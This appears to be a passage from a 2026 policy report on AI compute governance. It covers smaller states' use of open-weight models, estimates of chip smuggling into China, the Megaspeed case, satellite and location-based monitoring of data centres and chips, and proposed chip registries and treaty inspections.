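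Government projects still used American open models more often than Chinese ones in mid-2026. In CNAS's June count, 14 of the 25 projects adapting a named foreign model used Llama, so at most 11 used a Chinese one. The count covers only formal projects and would miss an official who installs Qwen on an office server. It also ended before K3 came out, and there is little public evidence of governments running K3.

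Several governments have restricted Chinese AI services. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use in early 2025, mainly over fears about where the data would go. Running the weights on a domestic server removes that danger because queries stay on the server. Local hosting does not remove political bias from the answers or rule out hidden flaws, so some security agencies will probably object even to a copy on a disconnected machine.

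### The encryption precedent

American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed to stop software from spreading once it was public. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters also printed the program's code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild it.

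Companies that obeyed the rules had to sell weaker products abroad. Exported web browsers used only 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using computers at his workplace. Foreign firms met the demand for stronger encryption, and by 1999 a George Washington University survey had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government relaxed most of the controls in 2000, partly because they were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to have it.

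Published model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, so trying to recall K3 would fail in the same way. Controls on future models are more likely to work. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper and run it on a home computer, but nobody can recreate K3 from its technical report without a large cluster of chips. A state also needs at least several hundred thousand dollars' worth of hardware to run it. And a model from 2026 will soon fall behind, whereas good encryption from the 1990s can still protect a message today.

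The old encryption controls had some effect on ordinary users, most of whom kept whatever encryption came with their browser. Restrictions on Chinese models might work similarly. They could keep the models out of the American cloud services that most offices use, but governments willing to download the models and buy a server could still run them.

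## Finding chips and data centres

If a ministry ran Kimi K3 on a single server, outsiders would probably never know. A cluster that could train a frontier model is much harder to hide, because it needs a large site and as much electricity as a small city. Observers can look for chips being shipped to a buyer or for the building where the buyer installs them. Most of the evidence on tracking shipments comes from chips that reached China in breach of American export rules. Smaller states appear in this evidence mainly as transit points, but an embargoed smaller state that wanted advanced chips would face the same investigators.

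### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch's researchers estimated the total in two ways. For the first, they started with the chips that left the legal supply chain according to indictments and journalists, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then discounted claims that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling.

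In simplified form, Epoch's calculation counts about three-quarters of the chips in the largest case and half of those in the second largest, which leaves about 190,000. If 80 per cent of that reporting is accurate, 153,000 remain. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each assumption, has a median of 530,000.

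The estimated total depends most on the detection rate. The same 153,000 would imply a total of 190,000 if investigators detected 80 per cent of smuggling, but 1.5 million if they detected 10 per cent. Epoch based its rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows how closely chip smuggling resembles either.

For the second estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each might sell in a year. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged the two estimates, which narrowed the combined range. But both rely on press reports, and some of the same chips may appear in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

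CNAS (2025) had tried a similar approach, using 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended CNAS's overall estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
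| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Trade records provide another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could goods shipped through a third port and recorded under another country's name.

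Individual shipments are harder to find in such records. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total between 2023 and 2025. That is about 0.5 per cent of the value in the largest criminal case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

The US government has also approved large legal sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, but the total is almost twice the 466,000 individual chips that Epoch thinks smugglers had moved.

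### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. The larger concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total did.

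The cases that have ended in admissions of guilt are smaller. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. The Justice and Commerce departments say 17 people have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Investigators can evidently reconstruct large schemes, and catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. But the buyers may have been using the chips for a year by the time anyone is charged.

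The second-largest case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. It grew out of an offshore unit that a Chinese gaming and cloud company set up in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at its sites. Nuclear inspectors would call the other 50,000 "material unaccounted for". They may have gone to China, or been in storage or at sites missing from the list. Epoch thinks anywhere from none to all of them could have been smuggled.

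The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over. But a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

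The affair became a political scandal on 29 October 2026, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing denies she is a spy. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, and no court is known to have found otherwise.

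American officials therefore had suspicions about two years before they imposed a public penalty. The Jakarta Post's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. The department says it followed proper procedure. Criminal investigations are slow, so the delay alone doesn't prove neglect. But the authorities' main difficulty seems to have been deciding what to do about a company they already suspected.

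Nvidia's position has also shifted. According to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Jensen Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some of Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

Enforcement also depends on smaller states, because American agents can't enter a building in Singapore without permission. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2026 his successor announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

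### What a large data centre looks like from outside

Woodward and Rogoyski put the power draw of a 100,000-chip cluster at 130 to 180 megawatts. That would be 5 to 8 per cent of Kenya's peak electricity demand of about 2.4 gigawatts, so the grid operator would have to plan for it. In France the same load would be hard to notice in national statistics, but it would still need a high-voltage connection and its own substation.

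Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Operators remove it with long rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Dozens of backup generators usually stand nearby. Construction takes many months, so analysts can compare a series of images and estimate when each part will open. They can also look for land purchases, building permits, environmental applications and job advertisements.

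Epoch AI's public inventory of large data centres combines satellite images with permits and company statements. Epoch's researchers identify the cooling equipment and estimate how much heat it can remove and, from that, the power and number of chips a site could support. These estimates can be far off, because an operator may install more cooling than it needs or leave part of a building empty.

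Putting a data centre in an existing building can hide its construction but not its power supply. xAI put its first Memphis data centre in a former appliance factory. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, photographed 35 gas turbines there from the air, although the company had applied for a permit for 15. A thermal camera showed that most of the turbines were running.

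Outsiders have also assessed sites in countries that publish less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that previously belonged to xAI. If Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Huawei site has about 100,000.

The national models described earlier needed far less power than a frontier cluster, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's ratio of 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip.

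| System | Chips | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier cluster | 100,000 | 130 to 180 MW |
| Switzerland's Apertus, main run | 4,096 | 5 to 7 MW |
| South Korea's A.X K1, main run | 1,536 | 2 to 3 MW |
| One rack running Kimi K3 | 72 | About 0.1 MW |

A reasonable guess is that a site stops standing out below about 20 megawatts, though there is no exact cutoff. Commercial data centres of that size are common, and from above, one full of AI chips looks much like one that stores bank records. A 20-megawatt site could hold 11,000 to 15,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips would take six and a half to nine months to perform the 10^26 operations that the 2025 export rule used as its threshold for model weights, and about three years to match the training run of Grok 4. A cluster below two or three megawatts can fit inside an existing university or telephone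 company building.

Better algorithms will make it easier to hide the training of a model with a given capability. If they keep halving the computing this takes every eight months, a training run that fills a 130 to 180 megawatt site today will need only 16 to 23 megawatts in two years, with the same chips and the same running time. Satellites can help find whoever is training at the frontier, but they will be much less useful for finding those who reach the same level two years later.

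Images also show little about who uses a site. Foreign companies use much of the capacity in the Emirates and Malaysia, so an observer who counted buildings there would overestimate what either government could do on its own.

### Tracking chips after the sale

A location check uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip replies with a digital signature that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

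Maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow response is much weaker evidence of distance, since a busy network also causes delay. A 500-kilometre circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so this check alone could not show which country the chip was in.

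*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, combines message delays with other server data (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia made it compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

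The system covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. But Nvidia has not said what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The system also covers only a small share of the chips in use. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000, and Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate.

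The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that compulsory location checks could make chips less secure. An attacker has less to exploit in a chip that only signs a message than in one that its manufacturer can switch off remotely. But however secure the software is, a defence ministry might reasonably not want an American company to know where its data centres are.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the US government if they suspect diversion. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Senate has included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. The administration had not endorsed the three bills by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls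 in defense bill* (2026).

Congress was still negotiating the chip measures on 3 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65 per cent. In May the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Informants could find smaller schemes that satellites and trade records would miss.

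Cloud providers can report who rents chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses computing power without checks on these customers. WilmerHale notes that the November export rule requires such checks for many data centres, and that an operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. A provider would normally know which customer used its chips and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer computed.

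### Registries and treaty inspections

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip by serial number, and owners would update it after each sale. No international registry exists, although Malaysia's disclosure requirement could be the start of a national one.

With a complete registry, inspectors would not have to count every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see n chosen at random, then:

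Chance of noticing nothing wrong = (1 − f)^n

In Megaspeed's case, 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or about 37 per cent, were unaccounted for. If they really were missing, a random sample of ten serial numbers would have had about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Small losses are much harder to catch. If 100 chips out of 50,000 were missing, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 to have the same chance of finding one. A missing chip would still not prove smuggling, since the owner might have moved or scrapped it without updating the registry.

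Inspectors can count chips to learn how much computing a state could do, but to verify a limit on training they also need evidence of what the chips did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would check it by taking snapshots from a sample of chips and repeating small parts of the training. This could work for very large runs, which use so many chips for so long that inspectors would probably detect them even with a modest sample.

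Such a scheme would need secure chips, a nearly complete registry and governments willing to admit inspectors. Companies would also have to trust that inspectors wouldn't leak their models.

| Tool | What it can establish | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and power records | Size and timing of large sites | Private researchers use them routinely |
| Customs records | Large gaps between countries' figures | In use, but incomplete |
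| Chip location checks | Whether a chip is near its approved site | Nvidia requires them of some foreign cloud companies; a broader legal duty is before Congress |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rents large amounts of computing | In force since November, on disputed legal authority |
| International chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip | Proposal |
| Treaty inspections | Chip numbers and training records | Proposal, with no treaty or inspectorate |

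### What monitoring would miss

All of these tools work best on large training runs. A rack of 72 chips can run Kimi K3 for a government department on roughly the power of one fast electric-car charger. Fine-tuning the model needs similar equipment for a limited time. Nobody outside could tell such a rack from any other computers in a government building.

Copied weights are even harder to track. Kimi K3's weights fit on a single storage device, and Moonshot has no way to count the copies. A registry could show that a state owned enough chips to run a powerful model, but not which model it ran.

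Outsiders can be fairly confident that no smaller state has secretly built a frontier-sized training cluster. Such a cluster would need tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers and a large new power connection, and someone would probably have noticed. Outsiders can be much less confident about smaller systems. Epoch's list of smuggling allegations includes one broker linked to 2,400 chips, more than SK Telecom's consortium used to train A.X K1. Outsiders also have no good way to count the governments running Chinese open-weight models.

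Monitored limits on training would make downloading a model more attractive to a smaller state than building a large cluster.

Renting access to a closed model exposes a government to the closest monitoring, because the developer usually knows which customer sent each request and can often keep a record of it.
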